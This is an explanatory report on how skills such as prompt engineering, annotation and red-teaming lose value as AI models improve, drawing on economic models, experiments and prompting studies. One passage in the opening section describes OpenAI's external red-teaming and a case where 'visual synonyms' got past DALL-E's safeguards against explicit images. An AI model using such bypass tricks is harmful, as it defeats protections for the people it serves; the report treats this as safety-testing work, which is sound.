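# How fast AI-specific human skills become obsolete as models improve

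## What is an AI-specific skill, and how can it lose value?

An AI-specific skill is a human skill whose value depends on the existence and the weaknesses of artificial intelligence (AI) systems. For example, knowing how to word a request to a chatbot is useful only because chatbots exist and don't always do what their users mean. Three skills of this kind have become paid work: writing instructions for AI models (prompt engineering), labelling and grading their training data (annotation), and attacking them to find their faults (red-teaming). Each new model has somewhat different weaknesses from the last, so part of what these workers know can go out of date with every release. Vu and Oppenlaender (2025), in *Prompt Engineer*, report a consensus among researchers, practitioners and online communities that prompting skills are perishable. How quickly they lose value is much less settled,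 partly because "obsolete" can mean several different things.

### What the workers do

Most of this work concerns large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to predict how a passage will continue. A prompt is the text that a user or company gives such a model, and small changes to it can change the answer a lot.

Prompt engineering means wording and arranging a model's instructions so that it performs better. Someone who does this for a customer-service chatbot might spend the morning drafting instructions, testing them on a few hundred sample questions, reading the failures, changing a sentence and running everything again. In the job advertisements that Vu and Oppenlaender analysed, employers wanted this writing and testing together with Python programming and the ability to connect a model to a company's other software. Techniques include few-shot prompting,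 which puts a few worked examples in the prompt, and chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to reason in writing before it answers. Because the user's message is now only a small part of what a model receives, practitioners also speak of context engineering, which means choosing everything the model sees while it works, including documents, tools and the history of earlier steps.

In annotation, people label, rank, grade or write examples for training or testing models. Developers need it because a model that has only learned to continue text may well follow a question with another question. To turn it into an assistant, they pay people to write sample answers, which the model learns to imitate. Other people then compare or grade the model's own answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answer that scored well. Usually a second model learns to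 predict the human grades, so that training can cover far more answers than people could read. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

The work ranges widely in difficulty. Mercor, a company that recruits annotators, lists image tagging and ranking answers among the entry-level tasks in its *Freelance AI Training Jobs Guide*. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese version of Josh Dzieza's article for The Verge and New York Magazine, describes harder work. Katya, an unemployed content marketer, joined a project on which hundreds of people invented questions a user might ask, wrote the ideal answer to each, and listed in detail the criteria that made it ideal. A single task took hours, and reviewers then checked the result. Annotators call such a list a rubric, and Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) compares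 writing one to designing the bar exam for lawyers. AI companies pay for rubrics because a computer can test whether code runs but has no comparable test for a financial analysis or an advertisement.

Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or misusing a system to find its faults before others do. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, organises this work. The company gives outside experts access to a specific version of a model, an interface, and instructions about the risks it wants tested. The red-teamers try prompts and study the outputs. For each finding, they record the prompt, the output, the type of harm, and a severity rating with reasons. In one campaign, red-teamers discovered that "visual synonyms" got past the defences against sexually explicit pictures in DALL-E,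 OpenAI's image generator. OpenAI strengthened the defences before release, so that trick presumably lost most of its value.

All three skills are complements to AI, meaning they become more useful when AI is present. A substitute is something that AI replaces. The workers also have considerable knowledge and skill unrelated to AI. Ruth Fowler, the screenwriter who wrote *I Work in Hollywood*, got a $52-an-hour annotation job by using what she had learned in her English degree to judge a mediocre passage of machine-written fiction. The AI-specific part of her work is narrower, such as knowing the typical faults of a model's prose or applying a grading scheme the same way to the hundredth answer as to the first. A lawyer who annotates contracts still knows the law after the annotation work ends.

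### Tasks, skills, jobs and titles

A task is a piece of work, such as writing the instructions by which a chatbot handles refunds. A skill is the ability to do a certain kind of task well. A job is a bundle of tasks that somebody pays one person to do, and a job title is the name for that bundle. A job can disappear while the worker's skills stay the same, as happened to two annotators, Katya and Fowler. Katya's first project stopped two days after she started, and the client then cancelled it. Fowler went through seven projects on four platforms between February and April 2026, according to Longreads (2026).

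A job title can even disappear because the skill behind it has spread. Offices once employed typists because few other people there could type quickly. Then every desk got a keyboard, typing became a small part of nearly every office job, and the job title almost died out. Counting typists would have wrongly suggested that people had stopped typing. Prompt engineering may be following the same path. In a sample of LinkedIn advertisements from April 2025, Vu and Oppenlaender found only 72 for prompt engineers, while those for four older data and AI jobs mentioned prompt engineering 285 times.

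### Four ways of losing value

Absorption happens when a model starts doing by itself what a skilled user once had to make it do. The clearest example is chain-of-thought prompting. Users used to have to ask for written reasoning, but the newest Claude models have a reasoning phase that is always on, according to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*. A larger example is the system prompt for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent (a model that uses tools to work through many steps on its own). A system prompt is a set of standing instructions sent to the model with every request. Anthropic deleted over 80% of this one for its mid-2026 models and saw no measurable loss on its coding tests, according to its *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026). For example, Claude was once instructed to write almost no comments in code, because earlier models often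 got them wrong, and it is now instructed to match the surrounding code. Most of what people had learned about which rules Claude needed stopped mattering within one model generation. However, some of the old rules guarded against rare accidents, such as deleted files, that coding tests could easily miss.

Automation by another AI system is different because the task remains but a person no longer does it. Old prompts need rewriting for OpenAI's model GPT-5.5, but OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* includes a one-line command with which Codex, the company's coding agent, makes the changes. In red-teaming, Ahmad and colleagues describe automated methods in which AI models generate the attacks and other software sometimes grades the results. They also describe a mixed approach in which people find the first examples by hand and a machine then produces many more, so automation can leave people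 with part of the job.

A skill can also stay just as useful but lose its wage premium, the extra pay it brings, other things equal, because everyone has learned it. This happened to typing. AI companies push prompting in the same direction by publishing free guides. Anthropic offers a general guide and nine others for particular models, which leaves consultants with less exclusive knowledge to sell.

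The worst case for a skilled person is a new model that makes their old know-how wrong. After absorption, an old instruction is merely unnecessary, but in this case it does harm. Instructions that people wrote for earlier models are often too prescriptive for Claude Fable 5 and can make its output worse, according to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5*. Telling that model to set out its internal reasoning in its answer, a habit similar to chain-of-thought prompting, can trigger a refusal. Developers also used to write the first words of a model's answer to force it into a certain format, a trick called prefilling. Claude models from version 4.6 on return an error when developers try this.

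Such advice may not carry over even between two models of the same generation. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that developers should drop their old checking instructions for Claude Opus 5, because with them it checks its work too much. For long runs on Claude Fable 5, however, Anthropic recommends asking for such checks explicitly. A technique can also stop helping for one purpose and still work for another. In July 2026 Anthropic found that showing its newest models examples of how to use a tool only narrowed what they tried, yet its general guide still recommends examples as a reliable way to steer format and tone.

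### Obsolescence and atrophy

In all four cases the person can still do what she could do before. Obsolescence is the loss of a skill's value because the world changed, whereas atrophy is the loss of the ability itself through lack of practice. Labour economists have often called both obsolescence. For example, Cedefop's *Preventing skill obsolescence* (2012), a briefing from the European Union's agency for vocational training, distinguishes "economic" obsolescence, where a job no longer requires a skill, from "physical" obsolescence, where the ability deteriorates through disuse or wear.

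One way to tell obsolescence from atrophy is to check whether the skill still works when the old circumstances return. A developer's skill at prefilling is obsolete rather than atrophied if it works as well as ever when he goes back to an earlier Claude model that still accepts prefilling. If an editor has let a chatbot correct her drafts for five years and no longer spots the errors when it is switched off, her skill has atrophied. Practice would help the editor but not the developer.

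Falling demand for a skill can also cause it to atrophy, because people stop practising it. This matters if demand returns, as it sometimes does. Prompt writers used to open with a role definition, a line telling the model what it was supposed to be. The habit came to be seen as outdated, but the news site The Decoder noticed that OpenAI's recommended prompt for GPT-5.5 opens with one again. Atrophy is a particular worry for oversight expertise, the human ability to judge whether an AI system's work and conduct are sound and to act on that judgement. The need for this expertise could grow while people get fewer chances to practise it.

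### What to measure

In *The economics of skills obsolescence*, De Grip and Van Loo (2002) tie the choice of how to measure a skill's loss of value to what caused the loss and how it shows itself. For AI-specific skills, there are four obvious candidate measures: the skilled person's effect on results, pay (especially the wage premium), the number of jobs that require the skill, and the use of the related job title. The effect on results can be measured by comparing a model's score with an expert's prompt to its score with an ordinary one, or by comparing how many serious faults an experienced red-teamer and a beginner each find in a day. Advertisements or surveys can be used to count both the jobs and the uses of the job title.

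A skill's effect on results, its pay, the number of people employed to use it, and their job titles can change at very different speeds. A new model can change the effect on results overnight. Pay changes when employers notice, and an employer who never tests an expert's prompts against plain ones may keep paying for them long after they stop helping. Employment also depends on the volume of AI work. If each task needs half as much annotation as before, but companies train their models on three times as many tasks, total annotation work grows by half. Job titles are easy to change, and a company can quickly rename its prompt engineers "AI engineers" without changing what they do.

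The cause of the loss also affects where it appears first. When a model absorbs a skill, the loss should appear in results, as the expert's prompt and the ordinary one begin to perform alike. When the skill is automated, a good prompt still beats a bad one, and the loss appears in the number of jobs. When a skill spreads, results hold up and more people than ever use it, but the premium for having it shrinks. Know-how that has become wrong can make results worse than they would be without it. A skill can therefore look obsolete on one measure and healthy on another. Allen and van der Velden found in *When do skills become obsolete, and when does it matter?* (2002) that Dutch graduates judged almost a third of the skills from their degrees obsolete after seven years, and that this had no relation to their wages.

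### Half-life

A half-life puts the speed of the loss into one number. It is the time in which a stated measure of a skill's value falls by half. If the value is V0 at the start and the half-life is h, the value after a time t is

V(t) = V0 × 2^(−t/h)

Suppose a specialist's prompt raises the share of insurance claims that a model sorts correctly by 16 percentage points over an ordinary prompt. If this advantage has a half-life of six months, it falls to 8 points after six months, 4 after a year and 2 after eighteen months. The same formula can be used to calculate a half-life from a known loss. A loss of a third in seven years, roughly what the Dutch graduates reported, implies a half-life of about twelve years. The measure has to be stated because the same specialist's pay might have a half-life of three years, or might still be rising.

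The formula assumes that value drops by the same proportion in every equal stretch of time, but the value of AI-specific skills often changes unevenly. Suppose the 16-point advantage holds steady for nine months, then a new model cuts it to 3. Someone who measured only at the start and after a year would calculate a half-life of about five months. That figure implies an advantage of 7 points at six months, when it was still 16, and a further decline in the second year, when the advantage may not change until the next release. Reporting the drop at each release is more informative for losses like this. A constant half-life also cannot describe a value that turns negative, as with the old checking instructions, or one that recovers, as with role definitions.

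Calendar time may be the wrong measure of how fast a skill loses value. One alternative is to track what models can do, often measured by their time horizon. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled human would need, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. The skill of cutting a long job into pieces short enough for a model to manage should lose value as the time horizon approaches the length of the whole job, however long that takes.

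How long a skill lasts also depends on how broadly it is defined. A single technique such as prefilling can become obsolete the day a new model is released. Prompt engineering as a whole may last much longer than any of its techniques, because it gains new ones as old ones drop out.

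## Why would a better model make a human skill worth less?

A user's skill with a model makes up for some of what the model cannot do alone. When the next model can do more, skill has less to make up for, so skilled users' results should move closer to everyone else's. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2025) puts this reasoning into a few equations and reports a large experiment. The results support the idea that the advantage shrinks, but they also show that people had to learn something new for the better model, which the equations leave out.

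### The arithmetic of a shrinking advantage

The equations describe someone trying to get a result out of an AI system, such as a copy of a picture. Quality Q runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect. It depends on the model's capacity θ (theta), the user's prompting skill s, and the effort x that the user puts into writing and refining prompts:

Q = 1 − exp(−θsx)

Capacity and skill each lie between 0 and 1. Because the three quantities multiply, the same effort raises Q more when the user is more skilled or the model is better. Each extra unit of effort closes the same fraction of the remaining distance to perfection, so the returns diminish. Each unit also takes k in time or mental strain, and the user tries to make Q − kx as large as possible.

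A sensible user stops when a little more effort would add exactly as much quality as it costs. The added quality per unit of effort is θs × exp(−θsx). Setting that equal to k gives the best amount of effort, x*, and the quality that goes with it, Q*:

x* = ln(θs/k) / (θs)

Q* = 1 − k/(θs)

For two users with skills s1 and s2, where s2 is higher, the gap in quality is therefore

(k/θ) × (1/s1 − 1/s2)

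A new model changes only θ, so the gap halves whenever capacity doubles. Take k = 0.05, a novice with a skill of 0.4 and an expert with a skill of 0.8:

| Capacity θ | Novice's quality | Expert's quality | Gap | Novice's effort | Expert's effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 6.9 | 5.2 |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.9375 | 0.0625 | 5.2 | 3.5 |

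With each doubling, the novice reaches the quality that the expert had on the previous model. This is the simplest form of absorption. If capacity doubled every year, the expert's advantage in quality would have a half-life of one year. It would never reach zero, however, because the gap is still 0.0625 when θ is at its maximum of 1.

The expert's advantage shrinks more slowly if her time counts too. With a penalty for effort subtracted from quality, her lead is 0.25 on the weakest model, 0.21 on the middle one and 0.15 on the best. On the better models she gets a better result and finishes sooner.

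The same equations imply that the skill gains value before it loses it. If θs is no greater than k, prompting isn't worth the effort. In this example, neither user benefits from a model whose capacity is below 0.0625. Between 0.0625 and 0.125, only the expert benefits, and her lead grows from 0 to 0.5. Her advantage starts to shrink with further improvement only once the novice can benefit too.

### An error about effort

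Jahani and colleagues write that a more capable model leads users to put more effort into their prompts. By their formula, this holds only while θs is less than e × k, where e is about 2.718. With k at 0.05, the limit is 0.136, and only the novice on the weakest model falls below it in the table. For everyone else, the formula predicts the same effort or less with a better model.

The appendix has the same problem. It splits the gain from a new model into a "model effect", which users get without changing their effort, and a "prompting effect", which comes from adjusting it. The formula for the prompting effect is (k/θ²s) × (1 − ln(θs/k)), which is negative above the same limit, and the appendix assumes that k is close to zero, which puts nearly everyone above it. If the expert moves from a capacity of 0.25 to 0.5 and works as hard as before, she reaches a quality of 0.94. She prefers to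 save some effort and accept 0.875, so the model effect is +0.19 and the prompting effect is −0.06. Under the appendix's assumptions, the prompting effect is negative for everyone and least negative for the most skilled, which contradicts its conclusion that the effect mainly benefits skilled users.

This means the equations cannot explain the experiment's main result, that changing the prompts helped a lot. The formula for the gap is still correct.

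### What happened when people got a better model

In a December 2023 experiment, Jahani and colleagues recruited people online, showed each of them one of 15 pictures, and asked them to reproduce it by writing prompts for an image generator. The final sample was 1,893 people. They had 25 minutes to make at least ten attempts, and the top fifth earned an $8 bonus on top of their $4 fee. Each person used one of three systems without knowing which: OpenAI's DALL-E 2, its successor DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with the language model GPT-4 rewriting every prompt. Software then scored how closely the images resembled the target.

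People using DALL-E 3 made modestly closer copies than people using DALL-E 2, by about 0.19 standard deviations. To find out why, the researchers ran the prompts that people had written for DALL-E 2 on DALL-E 3. These old prompts produced 51% of the gain. The other 49% came from the different prompts people wrote when they had the better model. The split is approximate, since the share due to prompts ranged from 45% to 56% depending on how the researchers scored similarity.

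The prompts for DALL-E 3 were 24% longer, with about the same proportion of nouns and adjectives, so people were probably adding description rather than padding. When the researchers ran these prompts on DALL-E 2, they found no clear benefit over the old ones, so the extra detail was useful only with a model that could act on it. Skill in the equations is a single number that carries over unchanged from one model to the next, but what counted as a good prompt in the experiment changed with the model. An expert who kept using her old prompts would have missed about half of the improvement.

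Weaker performers gained more from the upgrade than stronger ones, as the formula for the gap predicts. Rewriting prompts for the new model seems to have helped people at all skill levels about equally. None of the participants were expert prompt engineers, and they learned by trial and error what DALL-E 3 could do, in a median of 22 minutes. It would be hard to charge much for know-how that ordinary users can pick up so quickly. People who said they often used generative AI did somewhat worse than others, though this was one of many correlations the researchers checked.

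Automatic prompt rewriting by GPT-4 erased 58% of the benefit of DALL-E 3. GPT-4 tended to add unrequested details or shift the meaning slightly, which is a serious fault when the aim is to copy a picture faithfully. The result shows that automating a skill can fail when the software's goal differs from the user's. It is weak evidence of how well current models would rewrite prompts, because GPT-4 is several generations old. The experiment also covered only one upgrade of one kind of system, so it cannot show how the advantage changes over a series of releases.

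### A smaller gap on more work

An expert's total value depends on her advantage per task and on how much work the model handles. If the model's capacity doubles and her advantage halves, her total value stays the same if the value of the work doubles, and grows if it more than doubles. For example, an insurer might trust an early model with 10,000 claims a year. If the expert's prompt sorts an extra 25% of them correctly, it prevents 2,500 errors. A much better model might cut her advantage to 6.25%, but if the insurer sends it 100,000 claims a year, her prompt prevents 6,250 errors.

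This doesn't necessarily create more jobs for experts. One person can write a prompt that handles any number of claims, so a few specialists could end up with very valuable work while most others have none. Annotation is different, because someone who grades answers by hand has to spend time on each one.

### The last human step

Automation can also make the remaining human work more important. Gans's *The Last Ten Per Cent* (2026) summarises the standard framework. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo distinguish a displacement effect, in which machines take over people's tasks, from a reinstatement effect, in which technology creates new tasks that people do better. Prompt engineering, annotation and red-teaming are all new tasks of this kind, but unusually, the technology that created them may also take them over.

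Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, model jobs in which the qualities of the steps multiply, so one badly done step lowers the value of the whole. The title refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In the model, a worker divides a fixed amount of time among the steps she does herself, so when a machine takes over one of them, she can spend more time on the rest.

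Suppose a job has three steps. A worker who does all three has to rush and scores 0.6 on each, so the quality of the finished work is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.22. A machine then takes over two steps and scores 0.8 on both. She spends her whole day on the last step and scores 0.9, which raises the result to 0.58. Her care also matters more now, because a 0.1 drop in her score on that step would lower the result by 0.064, compared with 0.036 when she did everything. As long as no machine can do the last step, nothing gets finished without her. But once a machine can do it at 0.8, employing her adds only 0.064 to the result.

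This is why Gans and Goldfarb find that workers' income can rise while automation is partial, and why they warn against predicting job losses by adding up the tasks that AI can do. The gain may not last, for the same reason. Gans notes that wages become harder to predict once full automation is credible, because the worker may be contributing more than ever while her employer has a better alternative to her.

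People may not keep doing the bottleneck step for long if everything around it is automated. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, found that AI is more likely to carry out a step when it already carries out the neighbouring ones. One plausible reason is that handing work back and forth between a person and a machine is a nuisance, so a firm may accept slightly worse work from a machine to avoid it. If one AI system writes prompts and another tests them, someone whose only remaining task is to approve them is in a weaker position than the three-step example suggests.

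Other workers can also move into the bottleneck. In *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, the more easily people switch tasks, the more labour is available for the remaining human tasks, and the less those tasks hold back production. In the experiment with DALL-E, people adapted within half an hour, so a bottleneck in that kind of prompting would probably attract plenty of competition, unlike one that requires a medical degree.

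Pay therefore depends heavily on which part of the work is left. Gans describes research by David Autor and Neil Thompson, who ask whether automation removes the expert or the routine part of an occupation. If automation removes the routine part, fewer people qualify for what remains, so wages can rise even as employment falls. If it removes the expert part, more people can do the job, and wages can fall as employment grows. A model that no longer needs carefully worded instructions has removed the expert part of prompting. Many people can do the remaining part, which is explaining clearly what they want.

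High pay among the workers who remain can also be misleading. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026), a theoretical study, models an economy approaching full automation, in which total labour income and the number of jobs held by people shrink at the same rate. Average income in the remaining jobs may hold steady or even rise. A few red-teamers could therefore earn excellent salaries even if their profession had almost disappeared.

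### When the human stops helping

In the equations of Jahani and colleagues, an expert always adds something. In *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (2025), her contribution can vanish, because each worker is assumed to hand a task to a machine only if the machine is better at it than she is. The quality of the task therefore matches her ability or the machine's, whichever is higher. A machine weaker than every worker helps nobody. A better one raises the least able workers to its level, and one that outperforms the best worker eliminates all differences between workers on that task. They may still differ on other tasks, so overall inequality can widen or narrow as the machine improves.

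Something like this happened in chess in 1998, when the champion Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a match where both men could consult a computer. Kasparov recalled in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, a 2010 essay for The New York Review of Books, that he had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. With them, the match ended 3–3. Because the machines could check tactics for both players, Kasparov lost much of his usual advantage.

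But a new AI-specific skill, directing chess computers, became valuable, and for a time it was worth more than being a grandmaster. In 2005 a website held a "freestyle" tournament open to any combination of people and computers. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it using three computers, beating teams that included grandmasters. Kasparov credited their skill at directing the machines and getting them to look deeply into the right positions.

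The advantage of pairing a person with a chess engine did not last. At a freestyle tournament in 2014, teams of humans and engines won 53 games and engines alone won 42, according to Kevin Kelly's account in Wired. In 2017 an engine playing alone, Zor, won a freestyle tournament on the website Infinity Chess, and the best human-and-engine team came third. 2017 is only a rough date for the change, because such tournaments were rare and their results also depended on hardware and on the opening moves that people had prepared for the engines. In correspondence chess, where players may use engines and take days over a move, nearly all games in recent world championship finals have been draws, which also suggests that a person can add little.

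This evidence suggests that people could still improve on a computer's play for well over a decade after a computer had beaten the world champion. Chess has fixed rules and every game has a definite result, so engines can learn by playing enormous numbers of games against themselves. A model has no comparable way to learn whether it has written a good legal memo. Human help may therefore remain useful for longer in that kind of work, even though language models are improving very quickly.

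### How soon could a model do a month's work?

Nobody has a direct measure of θ, but time horizons give some idea of how fast models are improving. The nonprofit evaluator METR describes how it measures them in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays skilled professionals to complete tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI agent and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the time humans took. The agent's time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve crosses 50%.

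Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours. If the trend continues, the time needed for the horizon to reach that length is

3.6 × log2(167/27) ≈ 3.6 × 2.63 ≈ 9.5 months

This would be around September 2027. Growth used to be slower. METR (2026) found a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025, and at that pace the same increase would take about a year and a half.

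The calculation applies most directly to the skill of splitting up long jobs. Today somebody might split a 167-hour software project into six parts of about 28 hours each. If each part has a 50% chance of success and nobody checks the results between parts, the chance that all six succeed is under 2%. A person who can spot a failed part and have it redone is therefore very useful. Even when the horizon reaches the length of the whole project, half the attempts will still fail, and someone will have to identify the failures.

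Trying again doesn't always help, either. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and gave mixed results on the rest. A user who knows which tasks it always fails can avoid wasting time on them, but would have to learn this again for each new model.

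The horizon itself is also quite uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler examined how errors in the human times affect the results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. An error of that size in the 27-hour figure would change the 9.5-month figure to anything from 5 to 14 months. The doublings also aren't equal steps in difficulty. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, so models passed through that range much more easily than they could pass from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

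Real work is harder than these tests. METR likens its human times to those of a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project, and experienced employees can often do much more in the same number of hours. Its tasks are also well specified and a computer can check the answers, whereas most jobs involve other people and unclear standards of success. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from benchmark scores with figures OpenAI and Google published about their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. If horizons doubled every 3.6 months, closing a 33-fold gap would take about 18 months, but Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon has been growing more slowly than the trend.

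Task length may not be the main obstacle to automating annotation and red-teaming. METR points out that a thousand separate one-hour problems do not make a thousand-hour task. An annotator may spend a year grading answers that take her an hour each, and current models can already handle many software tasks far longer than an hour. Her job is safer than the length of its tasks suggests if the grading requires judgement that models lack. METR's November tests included some work of this kind, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the tests useful.

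## How quickly do prompting techniques stop helping?

Prompting techniques are the AI-specific skills whose decline is easiest to measure, because researchers can run the same prompt on an old model and a new one and compare the scores. Some techniques have become less useful within a year or two. Asking a model to "think step by step" now adds little if the model already reasons without being asked, and strict rules that seemed to help one model made its successor perform worse. Worked examples have become less useful in some model families and more useful in others.

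### Few-shot and chain-of-thought prompting

A few-shot prompt for sorting customers' emails might contain "Where is my parcel?" with the label "delivery" and "You charged me twice" with the label "billing", followed by a new email without a label. The model continues the pattern by labeling the new email.

Chain-of-thought prompting helped early models with arithmetic. Suppose a teacher buys five packs of 12 pens and gives away 17. If a user asked only how many were left, an early model would often give a wrong number straight away. If the user added "Let's think step by step", the model was much more likely to work out that 5 × 12 = 60 and 60 − 17 = 43, and so get the answer right. Users can combine the two techniques by including the working in their examples.

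The early gains were large. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google introduced chain-of-thought prompting. Giving the company's PaLM model examples with full working instead of only answers raised its score on GSM8K, a test of school maths problems, from 18% to 57%. Later that year, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues raised an OpenAI model's score on the same test from 10% to 41% by adding the phrase "Let's think step by step", without any examples. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Eccentric Automatic Prompts*, Battle and Gollapudi (2024) still found the effect when they tested Meta's Llama 2. Its largest version solved 18% of 100 GSM8K problems without chain-of-thought prompting and 63% with it.

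### Old techniques on newer models

*Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig, 2026) compares an older and a newer model from each of three families. Each task was to write a Python function from a real open-source project, and tests checked whether the code worked. The analysis covers 195 tasks, with three attempts at each. The researchers tried few-shot prompts, chain-of-thought prompts and contrastive examples, which show the model wrong explanations alongside correct ones. The table shows how many more tasks, on average, each technique solved than a plain request.

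| Model | Few-shot | Chain-of-thought | Contrastive examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +8.3 | −1.0 | +6.7 |
| GPT-4o | +2.3 | −1.7 | +7.7 |
| Qwen2 7B | −4.0 | −2.3 | −3.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +1.7 | −1.0 | +4.7 |
| Mistral 7B | +7.3 | +6.7 | +4.3 |
| Mistral Large | +9.3 | −3.0 | +9.7 |

With a plain request, the two OpenAI models each solved a little over 80 tasks, so few-shot examples improved GPT-3.5's result by about 10% and GPT-4o's by about 3%. The models came out 14 months apart, in March 2023 and May 2024, which implies a half-life of seven to eight months for the gain. Separate estimates from the three attempts vary widely, at 5, 6 and 12 months, because each depends on a handful of tasks.

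The drop may not be real. Rudyk and colleagues partly repeated an experiment by Khojah and colleagues, who had also tested GPT-4o. In the original experiment, few-shot examples raised GPT-4o's success rate on the same 195 tasks from 47.7% to 51.6%. That is about eight more tasks, nearly as many as GPT-3.5 gained in the repeat.

The benefit of few-shot prompting didn't decline in the other families either. Examples made Alibaba's older Qwen model worse and its newer one slightly better. They helped the newer Mistral model a little more than the older one, but the newer model is also about 17 times as large, which may explain the difference. Contrastive examples did better on the newer model in all three families. Plain chain-of-thought prompting declined clearly only for Mistral, and it was already useless for this kind of coding on GPT-3.5. All six models date from 2023 and 2024, when models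 didn't yet normally reason at length before answering.

In *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, Khan (2025) found a technique that went from apparently helpful to harmful. It was a prompt for GSM8K that called the model "a pure mathematical reasoning engine" and forbade it to use common sense or outside knowledge. Khan compared this prompt with giving the model the problem alone and with simply asking it to think step by step.

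| Model | Problem alone | Step by step | Strict rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini (100 problems) | 86% | 91% | 93% |
| GPT-4o (100 problems) | 88% | 93% | 97% |
| GPT-5 (1,317 problems) | 94.0% | 96.4% | 94.0% |

On GPT-5, the strict rules led to 79 errors, compared with 48 for the simple request. One problem described a phone as "two times older" than a one-year-old phone, meaning it was two years old. Because the rules banned common sense, GPT-5 took the words literally and added two years to the one, instead of using its better grasp of ordinary English.

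The harm on GPT-5 is better supported than the benefit on GPT-4o, which amounts to four problems out of 100 and could easily be chance. Khan ran each problem only once, and he labels his version of GPT-5 with a date ten months before that model's release, so it is unclear exactly what he tested. His title also overstates his results, since asking GPT-5 to think step by step still removed 31 of the 79 errors it made when given the problem alone.

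Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, tested three fairly small models on GSM8K. Mathstral, which Mistral had trained for maths, scored 83.8% with the problem alone and 86.1% with "Let's think step by step". When the researchers gave it worked examples from GSM8K's training set, it never scored above 74.2%. They suggest that imitating the style of the examples distracted the model from the maths. Qwen2.5 showed the same pattern more weakly, scoring 88.6% with the problem alone, 90.9% with the phrase and at most 87.6% with the examples.

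By contrast, Llama 3.1, a general model with no special training in reasoning, scored 67.3% alone, up to 80.3% with worked examples and 81.4% with the phrase. The phrase added 14 points, compared with two on one of the other models. All three models came out within a few months of each other in 2024, so the differences reflect how developers trained them more than how old they are.

### Reasoning without being asked

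Written reasoning still helps models, but many of them now do it by default. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, found a way to separate the value of the reasoning from the value of asking for it. They put the same questions to each model in three ways:

- They asked it to think step by step.
- They asked it to give only the final answer, without any working.
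- They wrote the opening of the answer for it and cut it off a few words later, which left no room for reasoning.

Researchers usually measure the benefit of chain-of-thought prompting by comparing how well models do when asked to reason step by step with how well they do when asked for the answer alone. But when one team asked 29 models for the answer alone, 43% of the replies on GSM8K ran longer than a few words, and most of the long ones contained reasoning. Even when told not to show any working under any circumstances, the models wrote long replies a third of the time.

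The most accurate model in the study was Qwen4-Max, Alibaba's commercial flagship, tested with its built-in reasoning mode switched off. On 398 competition maths questions, chain-of-thought prompting raised its accuracy by 16.0 percentage points compared with the forced answers, but by only 2.7 points compared with the requested ones. Prompting therefore accounted for about a sixth of the gain from reasoning, and the rest came from reasoning the model produced unprompted. This is a clear example of absorption, since the reasoning is still as useful but the human skill of eliciting it matters much less.

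The skill is probably worth even less to ordinary users. Few people tell a chatbot not to show its working, and when Ariel and colleagues left that instruction out, almost every reply on GSM8K was long. Users can no longer switch off reasoning in the flagship models of three leading developers.

The 16-point figure is approximate, because starting a model's answer and then interrupting it can affect some models in other ways. It is also hard to say how fast the skill lost its value. PaLM's 39-point gain in 2022 was measured against prompts whose examples gave bare answers, and such examples nearly stop models from reasoning. In Ariel and colleagues' experiments, five such examples cut the share of long replies from 44% to 4%. The 2022 gain is therefore more comparable to the 16 points than to the 2.7, and comparing it with the 2.7 would exaggerate the decline.

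A few-shot template can also become harmful. The five bare-answer examples raised accuracy on GSM8K by 2.9 points when models had no chance to reason, but lowered it by 5.7 points when models were free to reason. Someone who reuses a set of short, clean examples built for an older model could be making a newer one perform worse.

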